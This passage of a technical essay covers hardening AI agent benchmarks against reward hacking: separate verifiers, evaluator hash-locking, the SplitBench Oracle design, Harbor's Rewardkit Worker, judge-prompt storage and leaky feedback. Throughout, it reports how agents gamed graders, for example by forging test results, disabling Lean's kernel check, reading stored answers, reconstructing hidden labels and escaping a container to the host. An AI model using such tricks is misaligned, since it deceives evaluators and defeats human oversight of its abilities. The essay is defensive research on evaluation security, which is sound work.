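For some tasks, no other measure on the list would help. A separate verifier would still pass the labels that the telecom agent copied from a public repository, because the agent submitted them in the permitted file. The operator has to block the repository or use unpublished labels.

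Blocking all network access makes some tasks impossible or unrealistic, and Terminal-Bench's maintainers argue that agents show their abilities best with all their tools. Zeng, Liu and Lin decide access task by task. In 56 of their 69 tasks, the agent can reach only the service that runs its model. The other 13, which involve moving old software to newer versions, allow public network access. *IQuest-Q1* describes a compromise in which the infrastructure blocks commands that would fetch existing solutions, upstream code or hidden evaluation material. Its developers base the rules on cheating they have already observed, so a new method may work until someone notices it.

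### Locking the evaluator, and what it costs

Atinafu and Cohen kept the agent and the evaluation script in one workspace and tested two narrower protections in four combinations, which they call trust regimes. The first, *evalhashlock*, lets the agent edit the script but records whether the script's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, has changed, and then computes the score with a clean copy from outside the workspace. The second, *train_deny*, blocks any attempt to read test data or leaked labels during training.

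| Regime | Can an edited evaluator change the score? | Can training read the test data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *mutable* (no protection) | Yes | Yes |
| *evalhashlock* | No | Yes |
| *train_deny* | Yes | No |
| *full_locked* (both protections) | No | No |

The scripted attacks gave the same result every time. Under *full_locked*, neither attack succeeded in any of the 120 episodes run with each model, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate has an upper limit of no more than 3%. Ordinary agents, which had altered the evaluation in half of their episodes, still did so successfully under *train_deny*, but never under the two regimes that used the clean copy.

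The clean copy lengthened ordinary agents' episodes by a median of roughly 25 to 31%, while refusing access to test data added only a few percent. Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control that made no edits, and the full set of protections added about 2% to its running time. They attribute the difference to the ordinary agents' repeated evaluations, each of which triggered additional trusted checks.

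The 25 to 31% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the overhead of a separate verifier. Grading once, after hours of work by the agent, should add proportionally less overhead than running trusted checks after every edit. Starting a new container and copying files into it also adds overhead, which this experiment did not measure. The regimes also assume that the agent stays within the workspace and the operating system's rules, so they show which protection stops which attack, but not how well either would hold against an agent that attacks the machine.

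### Two benchmarks from late 2026

*Multi-step SWE* and *sudo L7* made opposite choices about where the grader runs. Each task in *Multi-step SWE* is a chain of 5 to 15 steps. The agent's workspace persists between steps because the agent continues from its own earlier code. Each step has its own verifier, which runs in a separate container and is not kept for the next step.

Some of the *Multi-step SWE* tasks require the agent to make a library faster, so the verifier has to rely on timing measurements as well as tests. It builds the reference library and the timing program itself. It also confirms that the library actually calls the function it timed, because otherwise an agent could speed up a copy that nothing uses.

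The *sudo L7* grader works in the agent's own container. It is itself an agent, built on the model GPT-6 Sol, which reads the transcript, runs the code and, in some tasks, opens the finished application in a browser. Heiner and colleagues do not explain why they chose a shared container, but a grader that investigates freely benefits from having the whole working system available. They acknowledge that the choice obliges them to guard against reward hacking, and they add several safeguards:

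- The rubric enters the container only after the agent's turn has ended.
- The infrastructure stops leftover processes before grading, after the automatic tests and again when the grader finishes.
- The grader ignores instruction files that the agent has left in the workspace.
- The step that collects the agent's changes does not trust the project's version-control settings, which could otherwise hide an edit.
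- The system takes the grade from the grader's own output, and checks the hash of the grader program against the official release.

They also save tamper flags, which are records of suspicious changes such as altered system packages. Test results go to the grader only as evidence, so an agent that rewrites the tests doesn't set its own score. The grader can also see the rewritten tests among the agent's changes.

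These safeguards cover the obvious routes, but each was designed for an attack that someone anticipated. The agent may have had up to five hours in the container and could have changed something they don't cover. Grading in a clean container makes most such changes irrelevant, even if nobody predicted them. Heiner and colleagues publish no figure for how often attacks get past their safeguards, so the remaining risk is hard to estimate. There seems to be little reason to accept that risk when the grader needs only files.

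### A setting that travels with the work

A separate verifier still has to take the agent's work as input, and that work can contain instructions for the program that checks it. The clearest example is the invalid Lean proof that received full reward in Zheng and colleagues' corpus. In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, and the kernel checks that the expression has that type. The agent's expression had the wrong type, but a debugging option in the same file made Lean skip the kernel's check.

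The agent had first tried to alter stored build files. This failed because those files were not part of the declared patch and never reached the verifier. The source file had to be part of the patch because it contained the proof, so the debugging option reached the verifier with it.

Zheng and colleagues trace the failure to a handoff with no restrictions on its content, which let the agent control one of the scoring step's options without forging a score or editing the verifier. They argue that rejecting patches that mention this option would treat only a symptom, because other options might have a similar effect. A more general fix is for the verifier to set every option that affects the check after loading the submission, or to rerun the kernel in a separate process that ignores the submission's settings.

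Zeng, Liu and Lin found a milder version while attacking a task about updating a web application. The verifier checked for warnings about outdated code, and a submission passed that check by turning the warnings off in its configuration. The verifier now captures the warnings inside the running program, where the configuration can't suppress them. For similar reasons, it reads the framework version from the running application instead of the file that declares it.

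The kettle verifier could make the same mistake with data. Suppose it copied the shop's database and used the prices in it to decide which kettle was cheapest. An agent that found a way to change a price could then make the £35 kettle the right answer. The verifier should take only the orders from the copied database and use its own list of prices and delivery dates.

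## Keeping the answers and the verdict away from submitted code

A clean container keeps out whatever the agent left on its own machine, but the verifier for a programming task usually has to run the agent's code inside that container. The code can read the expected answers, alter the tests or falsely report that they passed, even though the agent itself no longer can. Using a separate user account doesn't always help, because a unit test typically calls the submitted function directly, so both run in one process with the same permissions and memory.

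*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. SWE-bench's grading software applies the agent's patch in a fresh container and reads the result from the test log. A patch can add a settings file that the test program loads automatically, and code in that file can change every reported outcome to a pass. METR reported a model that inspected the call stack and found an answer the scorer had already computed. Zeng and colleagues grade command-line tasks in a clean container and repeatedly repair the verifiers, but their strongest attacker still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks when it could read the verifier.

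In each of these cases, the verdict comes from where the submitted code runs. Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, a grading framework, to move the verdict elsewhere.

### How split verification works

SplitBench separates running a task's tests from judging the results, a design its developers call split verification. The tests run in a clean environment, which is treated as if the agent already controlled it. The expected answers stay outside that environment with a trusted program called the Oracle. The Oracle sends in the test inputs, compares the returned values with the expected answers, and determines whether the run passes.

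One task comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The agent has to add Python-style steps to slices in ABS, a small scripting language. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` takes every second character, so it must return "ace". A step of −1 must return "fedcba", and a step of 0 must produce an error. In the original benchmark, one test file contains these expressions, their expected results and the comparison code, and it runs alongside the agent's interpreter. SplitBench divides the contents of that file.

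| Component | What it holds in the ABS task | Could the agent's code control it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent environment | The instructions, the interpreter's source code and the agent's own trial runs | Yes |
| Candidate | The source files that the agent changed | Yes |
| Evaluation environment | The rebuilt interpreter, the expressions to evaluate and a small program, the adapter, that evaluates them | Yes |
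| Observation | The type and value of each result, such as a string and "ace" | Yes |
| Oracle | The expected results and the code that compares them | No |

When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the interpreter's source folder with the original and collects the changed files, which form the candidate. It leaves out test files, compiled programs and anything outside the folder, such as a system tool the agent replaced. The environment that collects the files has no network access and runs none of the agent's code. SplitBench also checks the collected files against limits on their number and size.

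SplitBench then copies the candidate onto a fresh copy of the task's original environment, called the baseline, builds the interpreter and saves a snapshot. The ABS tests have 109 inputs, divided into four cases. SplitBench starts each case from its own copy of the snapshot and deletes that copy when the case ends.

A Terminal-Bench task shows why the cases need separate copies. The agent has to write a program that works in both Python and C. The original tests run it as Python and then as compiled C in the same environment, so the Python code can replace the C program with one that prints the expected answer. In SplitBench, the replacement is gone before the C test starts.

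For each case, the Oracle releases a challenge, which lists the expressions without their answers. The adapter evaluates them and returns an observation, which must be a single piece of structured data that has a declared form and is below a size limit. SplitBench labels each observation by the environment it came from, so hostile code cannot present one case's results as another's. A crash, a timeout or a malformed observation fails the case, and only an infrastructure fault leaves the attempt without a verdict.

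### What a forged result can achieve

Suppose the agent never adds the slicing feature and instead writes code that takes over the adapter. The code can print that every test passed, but nothing on the trusted side uses that message. The Oracle requires a list with one result for each expression and fails the case if the length is wrong. The code could make up a list, but the result for `"abcdef"[::2]` has to be the string "ace", and the challenge contains only the expression, so the code has to compute the value. Code that did this for all 109 inputs would contain most of the feature.

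This argument assumes that the agent doesn't already have the answers. The operator must therefore keep the hidden data secret, along with a random seed chosen for each run, but can make everything else about the grading public. If a test uses random inputs, the Oracle generates them from the seed, so even an agent that has read the Oracle's code can't predict them.

The Oracle must also never derive an expected answer from anything the adapter reports. If the Oracle computed the expected answer from a setting the adapter supplied, hostile code could choose a convenient setting and return the matching answer.

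Reading the observation is itself risky. In an early version of one task, the Oracle allocated memory based on a number in the observation, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. SplitBench now limits the Oracle's time and memory, and a case fails if the Oracle exceeds either.

Some tasks don't need an adapter. In a Terminal-Bench chess task, the agent writes the winning moves to a file, and the Oracle compares the text with the expected moves without running any submitted code. This is probably the better choice whenever a task's result is a simple file.

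### Converting two benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. For each task, one agent rewrote the grading and a second agent looked for ways to break it, until the second agent had no more objections. Both agents used Claude Opus 5.5. The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices.

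The review seems to have been essential. The reviewing agents found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions, including security problems in 67.

Of the 22 tasks that failed to convert, 14 needed something SplitBench deliberately doesn't support. Five depended on special privileges or system folders, four had a speed target, three required a running process, and two had results outside any folder SplitBench could collect. The other eight failed for reasons such as their size or a reference solution that didn't pass the task's own tests.

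Before admitting a conversion, the researchers ran submissions through both SplitBench and the original grader, including the official solution, an unchanged environment, plausible wrong solutions and attacks that tampered with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a conversion was admitted only if it rejected all of its attacks. The 230 is stronger evidence, since the original graders weren't filtered this way. But Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs the agent and the tests in the same container. Terminal-Bench has separated them since version 3.0, so a newer version would probably accept fewer of these attacks.

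### Agreement with the original graders

A secure grader is of little use if it fails honest work, so Houlamy and colleagues gave the converted tasks to two ordinary agents, one using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT 6.1 Sol. Each agent attempted every task twice under each grader, and after each attempt the researchers graded a copy of its files with the other grader. They left out five tasks whose original tests depend on something that copied files don't include, such as a running server.

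SplitBench and the original grader agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had edited the test files or added tests that did not compile. SplitBench ran the benchmark's own tests, while the original grader ran the test files as the agent left them. In five others, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. The last disagreement involved a program whose behaviour depended on timing.

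Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a similar conflict in a Northwestern University study of security patches. An agent fixed a bug correctly, but the benchmark recorded a failure because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file. Excluding the agent's test files from grading therefore also protects some honest agents.

The 98.7% excludes seven attempts by the GPT agent. SplitBench rejected their files because they contained symbolic links (files that point to other files), which two of the conversions wrongly disallowed. If all seven counted as disagreements, the figure would fall to 98.2%.

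The tasks also stayed about equally difficult. The Sonnet agent passed 121 and 120 tasks in its two runs under the original graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. The GPT agent passed 142 in both original runs, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. These agents were trying to solve the tasks, so the results show that SplitBench grades ordinary work much as the original graders did. It also retains any mistakes in the original tests.

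### Attackers that can read the grading code

For the main security test, the researchers told an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task. The agent attempted each task twice, once with limited knowledge (the task and a general description of SplitBench) and once with full knowledge (also the adapter and the Oracle's code, but not the expected answers).

| Outcome | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
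| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with public answers alone | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

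The percentages exclude the 53 attempts that the model's safeguards stopped, usually before the agent had built anything. To keep the safeguards from stopping the attacker, the researchers also told it in its prompt not to escape its container, gain extra privileges, send data out, or attack the host machine or the components that control network access.

The zero in the last row therefore covers only the path from submitted files to verdict, not the containers or network controls, whose code the researchers reviewed themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used a public vulnerability in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine. SplitBench runs on Docker, whose containers share the host's kernel, so a similar escape would defeat every boundary described here. Houlamy and colleagues suggest lightweight virtual machines as a stronger replacement.

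The attacker also had only one attempt at each task for each level of knowledge. An agent in training may make thousands of attempts.

The researchers also ran the same attacker against the original graders, where safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 completed attempts, 71 passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. Comparing the two campaigns' pass rates would be misleading because the safeguards removed very different shares of the attempts.

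Both conversion errors were simple. In one task, the converted grading never checked the server that the agent had to set up. In the chess task, a comment in the Oracle's code contained the expected answer, and the attacker with full knowledge read it. The reviewing agents had approved both versions. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review each conversion if the benchmark has no attack campaign of its own.

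### Weak tests and public answers

Most of the 64 passes had little to do with where the verdict was computed. Weak tests accounted for 47 of them, across 34 tasks, and the original graders accepted 40 of those same submissions. One task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test checked only that the correct number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. Another task asked for a mathematical proof, and the attacker either turned off one of the prover's soundness checks or redefined addition to make the theorem trivial. As with the Lean proof in Zheng and colleagues' corpus, the harmful setting was in a permitted file.

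Careful review had not removed these weaknesses. Terminal-Bench 2.0 supplied 29 of the 34 tasks. According to the LessWrong post *every benchmark is broken*, Terminal-Bench's developers spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had an adversarial agent try to cheat on all of them.

The Northwestern study found a related problem in security patching, where many benchmarks check only whether the input that caused a crash still causes it. Help Net Security reports that a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed tests written by the project's maintainers. One PHP patch prevented the crash by raising an error for unusual inputs, but this broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Even a perfectly protected Oracle would pass this patch if the crash test were its only test.

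In another 12 passes, the attacker used public answers that it remembered or found online. Both benchmarks had published their tests, so moving the answers to the Oracle could not make them secret. For the same reason, a separate verifier could not hide the public telecom labels.

### Faked implementations

In one of the three faked implementations, the agent had to add rolling-window statistics to a data library, but its code passed the calls to another library that already computed them. In another, the agent had to make a library reject header values that contained line breaks. It left the library unfixed and replaced the adapter's function with one that looked for a line break and reported a rejection.

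The third task was to implement a networking feature. The submitted code prevented the tests from running and wrote the whole observation itself. The attacker could work out the expected test outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, from the task and the Oracle's code.

Houlamy and colleagues do not count these as flaws in SplitBench, because the submissions returned acceptable values and never needed the hidden data. But they claim in their abstract that an agent whose code controls the whole test environment "cannot forge a pass", and the networking case looks to me like a counterexample. Comparing values protects a test only to the extent that the values are hard to guess. The slicing test is well protected because each expression has its own answer, while a test whose only possible results are "error" and "no error" is much less protected.

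The original graders rejected all three submissions, but only because each takeover targeted SplitBench's adapter. Submitted code also runs inside the original test programs, where it could report a pass without producing any correct value.

Keeping the adapter private would make such attacks harder to write, but wouldn't prevent them. Stricter tests could reject some of these submissions. A reviewer could also find the takeover code in the stored files or the agent's transcript. Houlamy and colleagues advise against letting such a review change the verdict automatically, because the agent writes its own transcript and could use it to mislead an automated reviewer.

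### Tests and tasks outside the Oracle's control

SplitBench makes an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Some DeepSWE tasks have thousands of them, and converting each one would take a lot of work. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench therefore accepts the pass or fail reported by the original test program, which runs in the environment that the agent's code controls. An agent must still add the requested feature to pass, because the Oracle compares values for that feature. But it could break an existing feature and hide the damage by forging the test report.

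The design also requires that the agent's work can be reduced to a set of files. SplitBench does not yet grade tasks whose result is a running service, which excludes many browser tasks because they end with a change to a live system. The kettle task, for example, ends with an order in the shop's database and no submitted code. The principle of keeping the expected answer outside still applies, but the kettle verifier would need another way to collect evidence.

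### Harbor's Rewardkit Worker

Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE tasks, has a grading package called Rewardkit. In its standard setup, Harbor copies the tests into a container, runs them against the agent's workspace and writes the reward to a file in the same container. In October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's verifiers, Harbor's developers proposed adding the Rewardkit Worker, which lets a grader run submitted code as an unprivileged user inside the verifier's container.

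The Worker and SplitBench both aim to keep submitted code from reporting its own result. The Worker keeps the expected answers in the container where that code runs and uses file permissions to stop the code from reading them. If the code gains administrator rights there, it can read the answers and change the result. In SplitBench, code with the same rights would control the adapter but would have no answers to read.

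| | Rewardkit Worker | SplitBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location of expected answers | In the container that runs submitted code, behind file permissions | Outside that container, with the Oracle |
| What must hold | The container's image, its permissions and the kernel | The isolation between containers, and SplitBench's own components |
| Use | Each task's author decides where to apply it | The framework applies it to every task |
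| Test cases | Share one container | Each case has a fresh environment |

A task's author can also undermine the Worker by writing a grader that relies on the submitted program's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. Hostile code can return the number for success. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the Worker's design document warns that such a grader is still unsafe.

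The Worker's main advantage is probably that it is easier to adopt. An author can call it from an existing Harbor grader, while SplitBench requires an Oracle for every task and an adapter for each task whose tests run submitted code. Terminal-Bench has begun to use the Worker. Under Terminal-Bench's versioning rules, a change that affects only the verifier requires regrading old runs but not repeating them, which should make it easier to add the Worker to existing tasks.

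This comparison comes from SplitBench's developers, who have an interest in its outcome, and they know of no publication about the Worker. Nobody seems to have published results from attacking both designs on the same tasks, so we don't know how much less secure the Worker is in practice.

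## Storing judge prompts, reference traces and private rules

In the kettle task, the agent submits no code, so the verifier has no hostile program to run. But the evaluator still depends on stored files and settings, and anyone who can change them can change the score. An agent that could read some of them could also pass without comparing any kettles. The operator has to decide who may read and write each one.

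### An inventory for the kettle task

The maintainers in this table are the people responsible for the evaluator.

| Item | Who may read it | Who may write it | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge prompt: instructions | Judge, maintainers | Maintainers, after review | Integrity; secrecy helps, but the design shouldn't depend on it |
| Judge prompt: rubric | Judge, maintainers; the agent may know the buyer's own conditions | Maintainers, after review | Integrity; secrecy for any criterion that gives away part of the answer |
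| Reference trace | The scorer that compares runs with it, maintainers | The person who records it, after review | Both, because it names the right kettle |
| Thresholds and weights | Scoring service, maintainers | Maintainers, after review | Integrity; secrecy is optional |
| Judge model and settings | Anyone | Maintainers, after review | Integrity |
| Output parser, the code that turns the judge's reply into a score | Anyone | Maintainers, after review | Integrity |
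| Credentials, such as the database password and the key for the judge's model | Only the service that uses each one | Operator | Both |
| Reward log | Maintainers | Scoring service, which can add entries but not change old ones | Both, because it holds the scores and the reasons for them |

The agent can't write to any of these items, and the judge can read only some of them. In sudo L7, the software-engineering benchmark, the grader doesn't see how severe each criterion is. The benchmark applies the severities after the grader has given its verdicts, which lets Heiner and colleagues rescore old attempts under a new rule without grading them again. Hiding the severities probably also helps keep the grader from softening a verdict that would fail the whole attempt.

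Reference answers can be corrupted even without an attack. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a contract-review system whose import program marked some clauses as compliant although human reviewers had described violations. When an agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge marked the report wrong because the report contradicted the stored label. An automatic optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Reference answers therefore need to be checked when they are stored, as well as protected afterwards.

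### Serving the files and recording versions

The simplest control is to serve every item from the evaluator's side and never copy it to the agent's machine. Wang and colleagues include this in their checklist for benchmark designers. They also recommend mounting evaluation scripts read-only and verifying them before each use.

The scoring service verifies a file by comparing its hash with that of the last reviewed version, and refuses to score if they differ. It should also record the hashes with every score, so maintainers know which version of the evaluator produced it. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues attach the model-written audit labels in BenchShield to a frozen copy of the evidence and to the auditor's configuration.

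The hashes should cover even settings that look cosmetic. Wahi had a judge rate 54 code repositories and compared its ratings with reference ratings. Asking for the reasons before the score, with the rubric unchanged, raised exact agreement from 23 repositories to 28. The original prompt had matched 25. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable.

An operator who rents the judge model from another company can't hash its weights, so they have to record the exact model version and regrade a fixed set of old runs from time to time. Ordinary hashes can also be forged, because anyone can compute them. When Wang and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Verified, they added a fingerprint of the patch, the task and the container image to each saved report, so that a report planted in advance would no longer count. They found no exploit that got past this check, but an agent that knew all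 three inputs and could write to the report folder could presumably compute a valid fingerprint. The operator should store the hashes out of the agent's reach or combine them with a secret key.

A matching hash shows that a file is the approved version, but it can't reveal a mistake in that version. Before a change is approved, someone other than its author should review it and regrade some stored runs to see which scores change.

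The judge also needs its own credentials and its own model endpoint, the network address that receives its calls. WebArena's agent and judge used the same address, so one stand-in model could answer calls from both in Wang and colleagues' exploit. Network rules should let the kettle agent reach the shop and its own model but not the scoring service. The infrastructure delivers the agent's work at the handoff, so the agent never needs to contact the scoring service.

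### Optimizers that edit prompts

Some developers use an optimizer, a language model that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps whichever version scores best. An optimizer that rewrites the judge prompt has write access to the evaluator by design.

In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a judge rated code from 1 to 5 and an optimizer rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the output parser filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. A person found the problem in an audit. If the parser had treated a missing rating as an error, the broken prompt could not have won.

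An optimizer can also exploit a judge without write access to it, so locking the judge prompt does not prevent every exploit. In another case, an optimizer editing the prompt of the agent under test made the agent begin every explanation with stock phrases that the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, splits the optimizer's work among several models. One diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the agent's prompt, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of these models has tools. A separate agent, the Orchestrator, runs the evaluation and is the only component that can apply a change.

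The Orchestrator first runs mechanical checks, which the Teacher cannot overrule. They normally reject a draft that adds more than one example or edits more than two instructions. They also reject a draft that tells the agent to read files or run commands, or that changes the output format. If S is the current prompt and p is the proposed change, PROCTOR keeps the change only if

M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S),

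where M is the result of the mechanical checks, T is the Teacher's verdict, S ⊕ p is the changed prompt and R is the pass rate on the training cases.

Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 iterations. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence for measuring a change instead of trusting a model's opinion of it. The automatic checks seem to have caught slightly fewer than 13, because the total includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi says only a human audit caught. The evidence comes from one developer's systems and one family of models, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases.

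The rule also has a weakness, because R comes from the same evaluator the optimizer is trying to satisfy. A change that only imitates phrases the judge scores highly raises R, and PROCTOR will keep it unless the Teacher notices. At least part of the score should come from something phrasing can't affect, such as the kettle task's database check.

### Agents that edit their own harness

An agent's harness is the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. A self-improving agent may rewrite its harness to raise its score. If the evaluator's files are in the same repository as the harness, an edit described as an improvement to the agent can also change a test or the output parser.

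Changing only the agent's instructions can give it a way to reach the evaluator. Three of the 13 rejections in PROCTOR were for drafts that told the agent to read files or run commands. The check that caught them looks for known phrasings, so it would miss an equivalent instruction worded differently. Removing the agent's file tools during evaluation is more reliable, if the task allows it.

The operator should keep the harness and the evaluator in separate repositories and give the agent credentials that cannot write to the evaluator's. The scoring service can then test the old and new harnesses with the same version of the evaluator, and the operator can confirm this from the recorded hashes. The decision to adopt the new harness should be made on the evaluator's side, because otherwise the agent could adopt a version that failed.

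### Task generators that write the reward code

Training an agent to use a computer takes thousands of tasks, and each needs a starting state and a program that computes the reward. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents to write both, and produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments.

For each task, an agent called the Generator writes and runs two scripts that put one virtual machine in the task's starting state and another in its finished state. A second agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward program. It can see the task and both machines but not the Generator's scripts or working folder, a restriction that Wang, Lu and colleagues call an information barrier. A third agent has the other two revise their work until the reward program can distinguish the two states and the other conditions for agreement hold.

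The Generator creates the finished state of a task, and a separate agent writes the reward program, because an agent that did both would tend to write a program that re-checks its own construction steps. For a task that involves buying a particular kettle, the Generator might create the finished state by inserting order number 1001 into the database. If it also wrote the reward program, the program might check for order 1001. An agent that bought the right kettle would then fail because its order had a different number, while an agent that inserted the same row would pass.

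The barrier doesn't rule this out completely, since the Discriminator can see order 1001 on the finished machine and might still look for it. Distinguishing two states is also a weak test, because a program that checks only whether any order exists would pass it, and that program would accept an order for the wrong kettle.

Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore filter the accepted tasks. Language models vote on each task using criteria that include clarity, consistency and risk of hacking. A model then attempts the task to show that it is solvable and that the reward tracks success. This should catch many broken tasks, but a model that is trying to complete the task as intended is unlikely to find every way to cheat. The barrier also separates only the two agents that build the task, so the agent that later trains on it still has to be kept away from the reward program.

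### Answers the agent can reach

WebArena kept the expected answer to each task in a configuration file on the machine where the agent's browser ran. The browser could open local files, so the agent could read the answer and submit it. Wang and colleagues used this leak in an exploit that passed all 812 tasks. Removing the agent's command line would not have fixed the leak, because the browser could open the file without it.

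They moved the answers to a separate folder and stopped the browser from opening local files. Their next attack on the benchmark used a different weakness, which suggests that the fix worked. Keeping the answers on another machine would be safer, because it wouldn't depend on finding every program that can open a file.

Results from earlier runs can contain answers too. Wahi's agents worked in folders that still held old evaluation files, and some agents opened these files and copied the expected answers. The agents scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean run, after Wahi removed the old files and the agents' file tools. They also scored 100% on five other suites, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% in clean runs. The missing tools may explain some of the gap, since a few cases in one clean run timed out when the agent kept trying to use them.

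A mistake in the contract suite exposed the cheating. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest agent would do, so a perfect score meant the agent had seen the answers. Wahi now plants such cases, called canaries. They work only while agents can't recognise them, because an agent that recognises a canary can deliberately fail it and copy the other answers.

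Removing answers from the agent's machine doesn't protect them if they are already online, as the telecom labels were. An agent can sometimes also reconstruct unpublished answers. MLE-bench makes its tests from public data on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Its program split each dataset into training and test rows using a fixed random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. An agent could download the original data, repeat the split and recover the hidden labels. Wang and colleagues did this for 74 of 75 competitions.

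Their repair used a new seed for each split and removed the private answers from the agent's container. But the test rows often kept their original IDs, so an agent with internet access could look them up in the public data. Where the IDs had changed, it could match rows by their contents. The second attack also succeeded on 74 competitions. A secret seed protects the labels only if nothing else connects the test rows to a public copy.

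The kettle task can avoid this problem by using invented products. A secret seed can set new prices and delivery dates for each run, so answers from earlier runs are useless. The agent can still find the new answer by visiting the shop, as it was supposed to.

### What feedback gives away

An agent can also learn a secret by submitting guesses and watching the score. Suppose a task hides a four-digit code. If the scoring service returns only pass or fail, an agent may need 10,000 submissions to find it. If the service marks each digit as right or wrong, the agent needs at most 10. It submits 0000, then 1111, and so on up to 8888. Any position not yet marked right must hold a 9, so the agent can submit the full code on its tenth try. A code of n digits could take 10ⁿ submissions with pass-or-fail scoring, but still takes at most 10 when each digit is marked.

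An exact score leaks the hidden labels in a similar way. If a service reports accuracy on 1,000 yes-or-no labels, an agent can learn every label in about 1,000 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. In the kettle task, a reply such as "right price, wrong delivery date" helps the agent narrow the choice much faster than a plain failure would.

In MLE-bench, the agent's container held a grading server that accepted unlimited requests and a leaderboard that showed the score needed for a gold medal. Wang and colleagues found that an agent could reach gold by submitting repeatedly, without solving the task. In the repaired version, the server's validation service checks only the format of a submission, hides the grader's error messages and stops after 100 requests. They report that these changes prevented this exploit.

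Format errors are usually safe to explain, because the explanation reveals nothing about the correct answer. Only the maintainers should see why an answer was marked wrong. A submission limit has to apply to all copies of an agent combined. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident shared a message board, so with ten submissions each they could have divided up the 10,000 possible four-digit codes and tried them all.

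PROCTOR limits feedback by setting aside some cases, called a holdout, at the start of a run. The models that propose changes never receive these cases, and the Orchestrator receives only the overall pass rate on them after each iteration. On the largest suite, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the holdout. Wahi takes this as evidence that the improvement was real, but the holdout gain was two of 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

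PROCTOR reveals more information during drafting. When the Teacher rejects a change, the drafting model receives the reasons, stores them and can try again, with a limit of three attempts. Wahi concedes that a draft accepted on the third attempt may only be better at satisfying the Teacher.

Reinforcement learning makes this harder to avoid because the agent learns from the score, so the operator can't withhold it. A private rule that affects the reward will influence the agent's behaviour over thousands of runs, even if the agent never reads it. The operator can leave out explanations of the score, but a long training run will probably reveal most rules that an agent can discover by trial and error.

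### Which rules to keep secret

An evaluator should rely on as few secrets as possible. SplitBench needs to keep only its hidden data and random seed secret, much as cryptographers design a cipher to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key. An operator can replace a leaked seed before the next run, but a leaked rule remains exposed for as long as it is in use.

Publishing the rules also lets outsiders find mistakes in them and gives honest agents a fair chance to comply. PROCTOR's instructions allowed its drafting model four edits and three examples per change, but the mechanical checks allowed only two edits and one example. The checks twice rejected drafts that may have followed the instructions. Wahi concludes that the components governed by a check need to be given its rules.

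Wahi still keeps one list private, the phrases that PROCTOR's checks treat as attempts to use tools, because publishing it would show how to get around it. The argument for openness is strongest when the agent has to compute a value to pass. It is weaker for lists of forbidden phrases and for judges, since an agent that knows the exact criteria can avoid the phrases or write to please the judge. Attackers also succeed more often when they can read the verifier.

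For some tasks, an agent that reads the scoring rule learns the answer. Heiner and colleagues don't publish sudo L7's real criteria, many of which test whether an agent notices a risk that the request didn't mention. In their one example, written for an invented task, the agent should warn the user that a requested change could permanently lose data. An agent that had read this criterion could give the warning without noticing the risk itself.

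In the kettle task, the agent already knows the buyer's conditions, and the operator can also tell it that any extra item fails the run, as a real buyer would want. The operator has to keep the seed, the reference trace and any canaries secret, along with criteria such as "tells the buyer that the £24 kettle would arrive too late". The operator can also keep the judge's instructions private, which takes little effort and may slow an attacker down, but should test the evaluator with an attacker that has read them.

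## When the agent's own words influence the judge

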